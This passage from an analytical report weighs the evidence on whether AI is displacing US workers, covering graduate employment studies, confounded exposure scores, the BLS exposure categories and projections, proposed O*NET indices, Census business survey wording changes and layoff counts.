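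*Graduating into Disruption* reports that after ChatGPT's release, graduates in the most exposed tenth of subjects became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors that employ these graduates, and the rest came from a shift into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail (Palmer, 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*). The paper compares the loss to that of graduating into a large recession. The loss shrinks as graduates gain experience, but the most exposed had not fully recovered by the end of the data.

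This study comes closest of these to measuring displacement because it includes people whom employers never hired, but it does not show that AI was the cause. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that earnings in the most exposed group were already weakening before ChatGPT. The slump in technology hiring and the growing number of computer science graduates competing for the same jobs would both hit those graduates hardest. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*, reports that students began to abandon the subject in visible numbers only about three years after hiring began to fall.

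The unemployment figures for graduates look less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in the summer of 2026, whether they compared recent graduates with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The two findings are compatible, partly because a graduate who works in a restaurant is not counted as unemployed. Also, if the most exposed tenth of subjects accounts for about a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment lowers the employment rate for all graduates by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss.

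The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market. That argument is less convincing if graduates are now taking jobs in shops and restaurants, where they compete with people who have no degree. AI may then be raising unemployment in both groups.

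### When any shock to office work looks like AI

Nearly all these studies test whether occupations or subjects with high exposure scores have done worse. Their results depend partly on what else the scores measure. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared GPT-4's 2023 ratings and the earlier index by Edward Felten and colleagues with a simple index of how much cognitive ability each of 773 occupations requires. The correlations were 0.70 for GPT-4's ratings and 0.85 for the Felten index. With an index of manual ability, they were −0.83 and −0.91. Both scores therefore come close to sorting occupations into office work and physical work.

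A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose that employment depends on AI exposure and on some other shock to cognitive work, such as dearer borrowing or a surplus of graduates. If a researcher includes only the exposure score, and all variables are in standard deviations, the regression gives

estimate = a + (c × r)

where a is the true effect of AI, c is the effect of the other shock, and r is the correlation between the score and cognitive work. Let AI have no effect at all, so that a = 0, and let the other shock lower employment by 10 points per standard deviation. With r = 0.70 the researcher finds a fall of 7 points, and with r = 0.85 a fall of 8.5. Either result would look like strong evidence that AI costs jobs.

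Rai also found that a wage difference that predated ChatGPT, which some had read as a sign that the scores predicted AI's effects, almost vanished after controlling for cognitive content. A third score, which Michael Webb built by comparing the text of AI patents with job descriptions, had a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content and practically none with the other two scores. It does not have this problem, but nobody has shown that it measures exposure to AI well.

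Rai treats the overlap as a failure of construct validity, which goes a little too far. Language models work with text, so even a perfect exposure score would be higher for lawyers than for roofers. The scores can be reasonable guides to what AI can do without separating its effects from everything else that has happened to office work since 2022. Controlling for cognitive content does not fully solve this problem, because the correlation of 0.85 leaves only about 28% of the variation in the score, and the control may remove a real effect of AI along with the others. The ADP economists had the same difficulty with education.

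Exposure scores may agree because they pick out the same kinds of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures and each time found that young people's employment fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed group. But Felten's index, which they used in three versions, has a correlation of 0.86 with the 2023 ratings. If both mostly pick out office work, a shock to office work would produce the same result with either.

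Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro (2025) compared a range of exposure scores in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*. They found that the scores agree weakly and sometimes disagree in sign, so an occupation can look exposed on one and sheltered on another. When they tested the scores against state unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020, no single score predicted unemployment, but a combination did. A combination can fit the data more easily than a single score, and the records predate chatbots, so this is weak support for using the scores to forecast job losses now.

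Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that do not would separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump in office work better than another exposure score could. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do this because ADP removes the firms' names, so they compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. But the decline was also greatest in the West and Northeast. If the states that use Claude most also have the most technology and finance jobs, the comparison is confounded in the same way as the scores.

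## The Bureau of Labor Statistics exposure categories and O*NET's planned indices

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. It published the categories with its ten-year employment projections, as extra information for people planning their careers. BLS combined five existing indices, all free to the public at the time, and made no new measurements of AI, so any flaws in those indices carry over to the categories.

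### From five indices to four categories

Three of the indices are theoretical. One consists of the 2023 scores from "GPTs are GPTs". Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues made another for *Generative AI and Firm Values* by having GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same framework. The oldest comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans's *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). The other two, the Anthropic measure by Massenkoff and McCrory and Microsoft's Copilot score, are based on records of actual AI use.

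| Index | Who or what did the rating | Part of O*NET used | Date of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Online survey respondents | Abilities | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | People and GPT-4 | Tasks | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tasks | 2023 |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude, sorting Claude use | Tasks | 2025, with 2023 task ratings |
| Microsoft | GPT models, sorting Copilot conversations | Intermediate work activities | Mostly 2024 |

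Felten and colleagues rated human abilities instead of tasks. They started with ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had measured. People recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, said whether each application was related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, which include written comprehension and manual dexterity. An ability's exposure is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

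score = sum of (ability's exposure × its weight) ÷ sum of the weights

The weight combines how important the ability is in the occupation with how much of it the work requires. Suppose written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity an exposure of 1. A clerk with respective weights of 20 and 2 scores (6 × 20 + 1 × 2) ÷ 22 = 5.5, and a bricklayer with weights of 4 and 16 scores (6 × 4 + 1 × 16) ÷ 20 = 2.

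This index covers more kinds of AI than the others, which mostly concern language models. But its raters had never seen ChatGPT, and an AI application can be related to an ability without performing it well. Felten and his co-authors take no position on whether AI will help workers or replace them.

BLS first converts each index into percentile ranks from 0 to 1, where an occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. The 2023 scores come in six versions, three from people and three from GPT-4. BLS ranks the occupations on all six and takes the median rank, which avoids choosing one version.

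Customer service representatives, whom BLS places in the very high category, illustrate the remaining steps. They have the second-highest score on Anthropic's measure. If that measure covered all 831 occupations without ties at the top, 829 would score lower, and the rank would be 829 ÷ 831, or about 0.998. Suppose their ranks on the three theoretical indices are 0.78, 0.86 and 0.90, and their rank on Microsoft's score is 0.97 (these four figures are invented). The theoretical median is then 0.86, and the observed median, which for two numbers is their average, is 0.98. BLS now has a pair of numbers for each occupation, and a clustering algorithm, which groups items that lie close together, sorts the 831 pairs into four categories.

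The medians give some indices much more influence than others. The Eloundou and Eisfeldt indices use the same framework, so their ranks should often be close. If those ranks are 0.80 and 0.85, the theoretical median must lie between them, whether the Felten index ranks the occupation at 0.1 or 0.99. The observed side has only two indices, so its median is their average, which can hide a disagreement. An occupation that Anthropic ranks at 0.9 and Microsoft at 0.1 gets 0.5, the same as one that both rank in the middle. This could happen for legal work, because Microsoft's score puts paralegals' occupational group level with farm workers.

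Ties are also a problem because Anthropic's measure gives many occupations a score of zero, and they all share the rank of 0. If 250 of the 831 occupations scored zero, an occupation with one small task above Anthropic's minimum of 100 uses would jump to a rank of 250 ÷ 831, or 0.30.

Some indices have no score for some occupations. BLS fills each gap by predicting the rank from the occupation's other ranks and its broad occupational group. It filled 211 of the 4,155 values (831 occupations × 5 indices), or 5%. All the gaps were in 75 occupations, so BLS predicted an average of 2.8 of the five ranks for each of them. The categories of these occupations therefore depend heavily on the rest of their occupational group.

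### What the Bureau warns against, and how people used the categories

BLS states that its categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. An occupation's category therefore does not show whether its jobs are safe. The categories also do not separate automation from augmentation.

BLS adds that the categories are relative, so "high" means only high compared with other occupations. If AI became able to speed up twice as much of every job, every occupation would keep its rank and category. The categories therefore cannot show whether overall exposure is rising, however often BLS updates them.

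The theoretical indices are based on AI no more capable than the systems of mid-2023, three years before BLS published the categories. BLS also warns that the usage data may over-represent early adopters, and that all five indices treat an occupation's tasks or abilities as independent of one another.

News coverage mostly repeated these warnings. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that 206 occupations, about a quarter, are in the very high category. It compared two of them, customer service representatives and web developers. BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, and that employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. A student choosing between these careers therefore could not tell from the category which one BLS expects to grow.

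Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, listed firefighters, dental hygienists and housekeeping cleaners among the occupations in the low category. He also reported that the Yale Budget Lab compared seven exposure measures and found strong agreement that plumbers have minimal exposure, but less agreement about jobs near the top. "Low" is therefore probably a more reliable label than "very high". A low rating still doesn't show whether employment will grow or fall, since manual jobs can shrink for other reasons. For example, BLS expects employment of food preparation workers to fall by 3% because restaurants are buying more pre-washed and pre-cut ingredients.

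Press coverage of an earlier BLS list was less careful. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported in May that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The 18 occupations have about 10 million jobs, so the net loss was about 20,000. Some of them, including customer service representatives, lost far more, while employment of medical secretaries grew fast. But older kinds of automation had been reducing employment in many office occupations for years, so a decline in a group like this is weak evidence about AI.

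California wants to use exposure measures as an early warning of job losses. Its Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, welcomed the categories in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* and said it was working to combine measures like these with its own employment data. In July, a month before BLS published its categories, the department and the California Policy Lab launched a tracker that counts unemployment claims by the exposure of the worker's occupation. Claims arrive quickly and come from people who have lost work, which is an advantage over chatbot logs. But the tracker counts a claim from a bookkeeper whose employer went bankrupt in an exposed group even if AI had nothing to do with it, and new graduates who can't find a job usually cannot claim at all.

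### How the Bureau's projections treat AI

BLS's employment projections are separate from its exposure categories. Every year it estimates employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations across about 300 industries. It extends historical trends, and staff then adjust the result for developments that past data do not reflect, but only if they find convincing evidence.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, describe how this worked for older technologies. When digital cameras were about to replace film, BLS projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014. The three economists, who work at BLS, present this adjustment as successful. The direction was right, but employment fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times as much as projected. BLS made no adjustment for self-driving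 lorries in the 2010s, and employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS's caution therefore worked for self-driving lorries, which arrived late, but led it to underestimate the effect of digital cameras, which spread fast.

For AI, the staff considered customer demand, which exposure scores omit, as well as time saved. In the projections for 2023 to 2033, they expected employment of claims adjusters to fall by 4.4%, because software can estimate damage from photographs. They expected employment of software developers to grow by 17.9%, partly because AI may make software cheaper and so increase sales, and that of personal financial advisers to grow by 17.1%, because the population is ageing and older clients tend to distrust automated advice.

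The projections have a different weakness as a guide to displacement. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. The projections can therefore show workers moving between occupations, but not AI raising unemployment. BLS says in the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. It also says it has no data for estimating how much more AI might raise productivity in some industries than in others.

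BLS projects that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 4.0% from 2025 to 2035, almost the same as the 3.9% it projected for 2024 to 2034. State forecasts can use the same assumptions as BLS. According to QualityInfo's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*, Oregon follows the Bureau's method, including the assumption that technology displaces workers gradually.

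### How the measures borrow from one another

BLS could not research every occupation in depth, so it used exposure scores to decide where to look. BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* says that staff began with the Felten scores and later updated them with those of Eloundou and colleagues. This was the start of a loop:

1. BLS used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research for effects of AI, and adjusted some of its projections as a result.
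2. Massenkoff and McCrory found that occupations with higher scores on Anthropic's measure had lower projected growth for 2024 to 2034, and cited this as some validation of the measure.
3. BLS made Anthropic's measure one of the five inputs to its exposure categories.

Anthropic's measure also gives zero to any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated below 0.5, so the 2023 ratings enter the loop twice.

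The circularity is weaker than it appears. The scores determined which occupations BLS researched, but not what it concluded, and BLS projected strong growth for some highly exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory also found no link between the 2023 ratings alone and projected growth, although there should have been one if the projections had simply copied the ratings. The filter in Anthropic's measure probably changes little, because 97% of the tasks that Anthropic observed in Claude use had a rating of 0.5 or more. Agreement with a forecast is still weak validation, because BLS staff and the people who built the scores could share mistaken expectations.

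BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that staff still use exposure estimates to set research priorities. If they use the new categories to prepare the 2026 to 2036 projections, which are due in 2027, Claude logs will influence which occupations they examine for effects of AI. Any later check of Anthropic's measure against those projections would then be partly circular.

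The five indices overlap so much that they provide only roughly three pieces of evidence: survey respondents' views in 2020 of which abilities AI relates to, judgements in 2023 of which tasks a language model could speed up, and records of what the users of two chatbots asked for. Eloundou's and Eisfeldt's indices differ mainly in who applied the rubric, and Anthropic's uses the resulting ratings as a filter. Only the Felten index and Microsoft's score do not use the rubric, and both still take their descriptions of jobs from O*NET.

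Agreement among these three is somewhat informative. Microsoft's score, which is based on real conversations, agrees fairly closely with the 2023 ratings, so the rubric helps identify the work people use AI for. But none of the five indices contains data on hiring, hours or dismissals, so a combination of them wouldn't either.

### The sixteen indices proposed for O*NET

The Labor Department may eventually publish its own exposure ratings. The June 2026 review by Putka and colleagues recommends 16 indices, but the O*NET programme has not said that it will adopt them.

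Putka and his co-authors found that 16 of their 19 core studies used O*NET in some way. They object that most research on AI's impact treats a job as little more than a list of tasks. Psychologists who study work also count contextual performance, which is behaviour that helps an organisation function, such as cooperating with colleagues or volunteering to train new staff. Putka's team expects AI to affect this behaviour far less than it affects tasks, and so thinks earlier studies may have overstated how much of a job AI can do. This is plausible, but the team does not test it.

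They also criticise the sources of the ratings. A person who knows a job well may know little about AI, and an AI expert may know little about the job, so averaging their opinions does not supply the knowledge each lacks. Logs from Claude and Copilot record actual use, but cover only a narrow range of the ways AI can be used at work.

In the proposed system, several language models would rate each item several times, and O*NET would publish the average.

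| Indices | What the language models would judge |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Whether AI has the knowledge and skills that an occupation requires, and which skills are related to AI |
| 5–8 | Whether AI can automate or augment each task, and an occupation's tasks taken together |
| 9–12 | Whether AI can automate or augment contextual behaviour, one behaviour at a time and taken together |
| 13–16 | Whether AI can automate or augment an occupation as a whole, or the job described in a single advert |

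The proposal would fix two of the faults that BLS admits in its categories. From index 5 onwards, every automation rating has a matching augmentation rating, so users could tell the two apart. O*NET could also rerun the ratings whenever AI improves, instead of being limited to the systems of mid-2023. Publishing past ratings, as Putka and his co-authors recommend, would let users follow changes over time. But O*NET would sometimes have to replace the models that do the rating, and a new model can change the scores even if AI's effect on the work has not changed. Anthropic found that about half of an apparent rise in automation came from replacing the model that assigned the labels. O*NET would need to have the old and new models rate the same items before treating a change in scores as a trend.

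Platform selection would not affect the 16 indices, because none of them uses chatbot logs. Putka and his co-authors wanted to avoid depending on outside data that a company might stop maintaining, a risk that BLS accepted when it built its categories. But without those logs, O*NET would have no evidence of what people use AI for.

The indices would only partly solve the problem of adding up task scores. Rating an occupation as a whole lets a model account for how its tasks depend on one another, and comparing that rating with the average of the task ratings would show whether this matters. But O*NET does not record how long tasks take or in what order people do them, so the model would have to guess. O*NET also has no list of contextual behaviours for each occupation, so language models would write the lists and then rate them, without anybody asking workers whether they do these things.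 The advert-based indices would show differences between jobs with the same title if the adverts describe the jobs accurately.

Using several models would reduce random error, and the spread between their ratings would show users how uncertain a rating is. This matters because GPT-5, Gemini and Claude gave such different results when Yin and colleagues had them apply the 2023 rubric. Averaging helps less if the models make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on much of the same text.

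The plan for checking the indices could also preserve old mistakes. Putka and his co-authors suggest measuring how consistent the ratings are, comparing them with expert opinion and earlier indices, and testing whether the 16 indices relate to one another as theory predicts. A new index that corrected errors in the 2023 scores would agree with them less, so it could look worse when compared with earlier indices. Their proposed checks do not include comparing the ratings with AI's measured performance on the work, or with changes in hiring and hours in the rated occupations.

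## Asking firms and workers directly: the Census business survey and layoff counts

A survey can ask a manager whether AI has changed the number of staff, or ask a worker why a job ended, without using a task list. Such questions need no rubric or crosswalk, and they cover every AI product, not just those whose makers publish logs. They can also capture how employers reorganise work, which exposure scores miss. But the answers seldom identify the occupation that changed, and they depend on what people know, how they understand the question and what they want others to believe.

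### The Census Bureau's survey and its changing question

The largest survey of this kind is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers American employers outside farming. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys a different panel every two weeks, reaching each business every twelve weeks for a year. About 117,000 businesses, or around 10%, replied during the latest round of extra AI questions, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. With that many replies, random error is small, but the results could mislead if the other 90% use AI more or less than those who answered.

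From September 2023 the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau meant the question to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. But Goldschlag points out that one business may need AI to make what it sells while another uses it only to automate customer service, and it is not obvious that both should count.

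In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question to cover a business's use of AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured share of firms using AI jumped to about 18%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, shows that the jump varied widely between industries. Measured use rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, to about 33%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from about 5%. The new wording therefore reduced the ratio of measured use in professional services to that in manufacturing from almost five to less than three.

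By early October 2026 the figure had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The rise since November 2025 is more trustworthy than the jump, because the wording stayed the same during the rise. The wording has since changed again. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how an executive order led the Bureau to ask from 19 October about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write adverts may not think of it as super intelligence, so a dip after October would not necessarily mean that firms were giving up AI.

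Surveys also disagree because some count firms and others count people. Allen compares three from late 2025.

| Survey | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census business survey | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, of workers | Share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, of executives | Share of workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

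Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and a fifth of its staff use it. The adoption rate is then 10% if measured as the share of firms that use AI, 91% as the share of workers employed at such firms, or 18% as the share of workers who use it themselves.

Allen thinks such differences in what the surveys count, and in the firms they sample, are the biggest reason for the gaps, but they do not seem to explain them fully. Bonney and colleagues calculated that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, still far below the executives' 78%. Wording may explain some of the rest, since people used to the old Census question may still think they are being asked only about substantial uses. Allen also suggests executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

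### What firms report about staff and tasks

The Bureau has twice added a supplement, a longer set of AI questions, to the survey. One question asks how AI use affected "this business's total employment" over the past six months. Tabarrok (2026) gives the results in *AI and Employment*.

| Effect of AI on total employment | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
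| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The percentages most likely refer to firms that use AI, not to all firms. In the first round 5.4% reported a change in employment, but only about 5% of all firms were using AI. If the second round has the same base, the share of all firms that cut staff because of AI was

first round: 5% × 2.6% = 0.13%

second round: 18% × 2.0% = 0.36%

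Cuts became less common among AI users but almost three times as common among all firms. The broader wording probably contributed to both changes, because many firms that use AI lightly counted as users for the first time.

Nearly equal numbers of firms in the table report increases and decreases, but a firm that hired one person offsets a firm that dismissed fifty, so the table does not show that AI creates as many jobs as it destroys. Tabarrok reports that weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result, which makes it less likely that large firms are cutting jobs while small ones hire. The weighted figures still do not measure how many jobs each firm added or cut.

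The question also covers only the firm's own use of AI. If a copywriting agency loses its clients to chatbots, it may cut half its staff without using AI itself. If the agency closes, it drops out of the survey.

The supplement also asks about tasks, but it lets each firm decide what a task is. Tabarrok reports that among firms using AI, 44% said it improved work an employee already did, 10% that it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it did something nobody had done before. Bonney and colleagues put the share that used AI only to augment tasks at 66%. The figures are consistent if the 66% is a share of only those firms that noticed some effect on tasks, which would be about half of all users.

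Few firms have replaced much work. Of those that had replaced any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The share that had replaced a large number rose from 2.4% in the first supplement to 7.1% in the second, which would be about one firm in 800 across the economy:

18% × 10% × 7.1% = 0.13%

The Bureau revised the question about tasks between the two rounds (U.S. Census Bureau, *Non-Substantive Change Request*, 2025), so part of the rise may come from the revision. The phrase "a large number" also has no fixed meaning without a standard list of tasks. One accounting firm may count invoicing as one task, while another may count it as ten.

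*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also tests which kinds of AI use go with job cuts. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report falling employment. The number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link with cuts after controlling for those two factors. This is only a correlation, and a firm short of money may reorganise and dismiss people for reasons unrelated to AI. But it fits the view that AI affects jobs mainly when an employer reorganises the work. Tabarrok reports that most firms using AI (64%) had changed nothing about the business in order to use it.

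Executives in other countries give similar answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, and nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Asking workers why they lost a job

Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned a YouGov poll that asked 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI. Dixon reported the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

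Dixon presents the 3 per cent figure as a sign that AI has not caused substantial job losses, but about 160 million Americans have jobs, so it would mean about 4.8 million people. BLS estimates that 7.4 million people lost jobs for economic reasons from 2023 to 2025, and that 67.6 per cent of them, about 5 million, had work again by January 2026. The periods differ by some months, and the BLS figure excludes self-employed people, but AI can hardly have caused nearly all of those 5 million losses.

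The 3% is probably too high for the people YouGov asked. It represents only about 38 respondents, and if 2% of those surveyed ticked the wrong box or mistakenly blamed AI, they would account for about 25 of the 38. Between 3% and 4% were not sure whether AI had affected their jobs in these ways. But the survey left out everybody who was out of work, including people who lost a job to AI and have not found another. Leaving them out lowers the figure, and nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from mistaken answers.

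BLS asks a much larger sample, but not about AI. Every two years since 1984, it has added questions about lost jobs to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), people who lost a job can choose from these reasons:

- the plant or company closed or moved
- there was insufficient work
- the employer abolished the position or shift
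- a seasonal job ended
- their own business failed
- some other reason

Only the first three count as displacement. If software takes over a translator's work, the translator would probably report an abolished position, as would someone who lost a job in a merger. A copywriter whose clients turned to chatbots might report insufficient work, or a closure if their agency failed. Job losses caused by AI can therefore appear under any of the three reasons, and none identifies AI as the cause.

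The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the reasons for job loss among workers who had held the lost job for at least three years. There were 3.3 million such workers in 2023–25, up from 2.6 million in the period covered by its *Worker Displacement* (2024).

| Reason | 2021–23 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Position or shift abolished | 967,000 | 1,477,000 |
| Plant or company closed or moved | 941,000 | 1,084,000 |
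| Insufficient work | 670,000 | 762,000 |

The breakdown by industry gives little support to the idea that AI is replacing people, although abolished positions account for about two-thirds of the increase, as one might expect if it were. Displacement rose by 121,000 in professional and technical services, where many firms use AI, but by 215,000 in manufacturing, where fewer do. It hardly changed in the information sector, one of the heaviest users of AI.

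The three-year rule also excludes most of the young workers for whom payroll records show the clearest decline. Only 54,000 of the 3.3 million were aged 20 to 24, because few people that young have held a job for three years.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI job losses comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It adds up the cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, of which employers attributed 20,992, or 28%, to AI. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 and 214,218 since 2023, when the firm began counting AI as a separate reason, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

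AI accounts for 21% of all cuts this year, partly because other cuts fell. Total cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have made up about 12% of it.

The monthly figures also vary too much to measure a gradual change in technology. The November count for AI was more than 16 times October's. In May it was 38,579, according to CME Group (2026), so May and November together provide 42% of this year's total. A few large companies can produce such a jump. CME Group also advises caution because the tally does not separate cuts that are due soon from those planned for later. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its product supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Many of those workers would leave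 years after the announcement, and the company may change its plans.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that overhired during the pandemic looks better if it presents the correction as a move to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that economists and industry leaders doubt many of the layoffs attributed to AI were caused by it, and that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free money for AI investment. In those companies, AI is a cause of the layoffs even though it does none of the dismissed workers' tasks.

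AI spending is probably small for most employers, though not for companies building their own data centres. Atlanta Fed (2026) found that firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. For a firm with 1,000 staff, the extra $710 per employee comes to $710,000, or about seven salaries of $100,000.

Other employers have reasons not to mention AI, since doing so can anger staff and customers. They can describe the same decision as restructuring. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) lists restructuring as the leading reason for job cuts in November 2025, with 20,217 cuts against 6,280 for AI. New York State seeks a more deliberate answer by asking about AI on the notices that employers must file before a mass layoff. But executives who tell investors that AI makes the firm leaner may not want to say so on an official form that unions and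 local politicians will read.

According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast think that an employer who cites AI as a reason for job cuts should name the work it changes. The claim would then be easier to check, since one could ask whether AI can do that work and whether the company uses it. But this would again require a description of tasks, written by the employer.

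Workers' answers to YouGov imply about 4.8 million jobs lost to AI since 2023, more than 20 times Challenger's total from employers' announcements. Challenger misses small employers and unannounced cuts, while wrong answers probably inflate the YouGov figure. The true number could lie anywhere between the two, or even below Challenger's total if many employers blame AI without good reason.

### Posts that employers never advertise

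Human resources executives say AI shows up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals, according to SIEPR. Employers do not have to file a notice when they decide not to post a vacancy, and the person who would have filled it does not know the job would have existed.

Suppose a company has 1,000 translators and, because of AI, ends up with 400 fewer than it would otherwise have had. The surveys and layoff counts will record different things depending on how this happens.

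| What the company does | Census business survey | Layoff tally | Displaced-worker survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 400 and blames AI | Decrease | 400 cuts due to AI | 400 abolished positions |
| Dismisses 400 and calls it restructuring | Decrease, if the manager credits AI | 400 cuts, none due to AI | 400 abolished positions |
| Does not replace 400 who retire or resign | Decrease, if the manager credits AI | Nothing | Nothing |
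| Wins enough work for 1,400 translators but hires nobody | Probably "no change" | Nothing | Nothing |

The Census survey does best because it asks about total employment and so can detect the third case. In the fourth case, a manager who carefully considers what would have happened without AI should answer that AI reduced employment, but most respondents would probably compare today's staff with the staff of six months ago and see no difference. The 95.7% who reported no change may therefore include firms that would have grown without AI.

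The Atlanta Fed came closer to measuring the missing vacancies in March 2026, when it asked firms how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next twelve months, separately for workers with and without college degrees. The answers can cover jobs that a firm will never advertise, but they are forecasts, which depend on who makes them. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

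## What official statistics would need to track displacement

Official statistics can reflect the loss of jobs that employers never advertise. If translation agencies stop hiring, fewer people in their early twenties will start work as translators. To detect this, a statistical agency needs data on each worker's occupation, hours and employer, updated at least every few months and covering enough people to tell a real change from chance. None of the four main sources of US labour data meets all these conditions.

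### What the four main sources record

The Current Population Survey is the only one of the four that covers people without jobs. Interviewers ask every month about occupation, hours and age. But the survey does not link workers to particular firms, and it classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job.

In the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics programme, BLS asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what those people earn. BLS combines three years of answers to cover about 1.1 million workplaces, so older answers dilute a sudden fall in employment. The programme does not collect workers' ages or hours.

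The job openings survey counts vacancies, hires and departures each month at about 21,000 workplaces. It does not record which occupations the vacancies are in, though it would otherwise be the natural place to look for missing ones.

Unemployment-insurance wage records come from employers' quarterly reports to their state of what they paid each employee. They cover nearly all payroll jobs and identify both the worker and the employer, but in most states they don't include occupation or hours.

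| Source | Occupation | Hours | Employer | Frequency | Enough people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Yes | Yes | Industry only | Monthly | Only for large groups |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Yes | No | Yes | Yearly, from three years of answers | Yes, but without ages |
| Job openings survey | No | No | Yes | Monthly | Only for broad industries |
| Wage records | In a few states | In a few states | Yes | Quarterly | Yes |

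Suppose an agency keeps its ten translators but cuts their hours by a fifth because AI now writes the first drafts. The household survey is unlikely to reach any of the ten. The occupational programme still counts ten translators, and the job openings survey records nothing because nobody has left. The wage records show that ten people earned less, but not that they were translators or that they worked fewer hours.

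### How few people the monthly survey reaches

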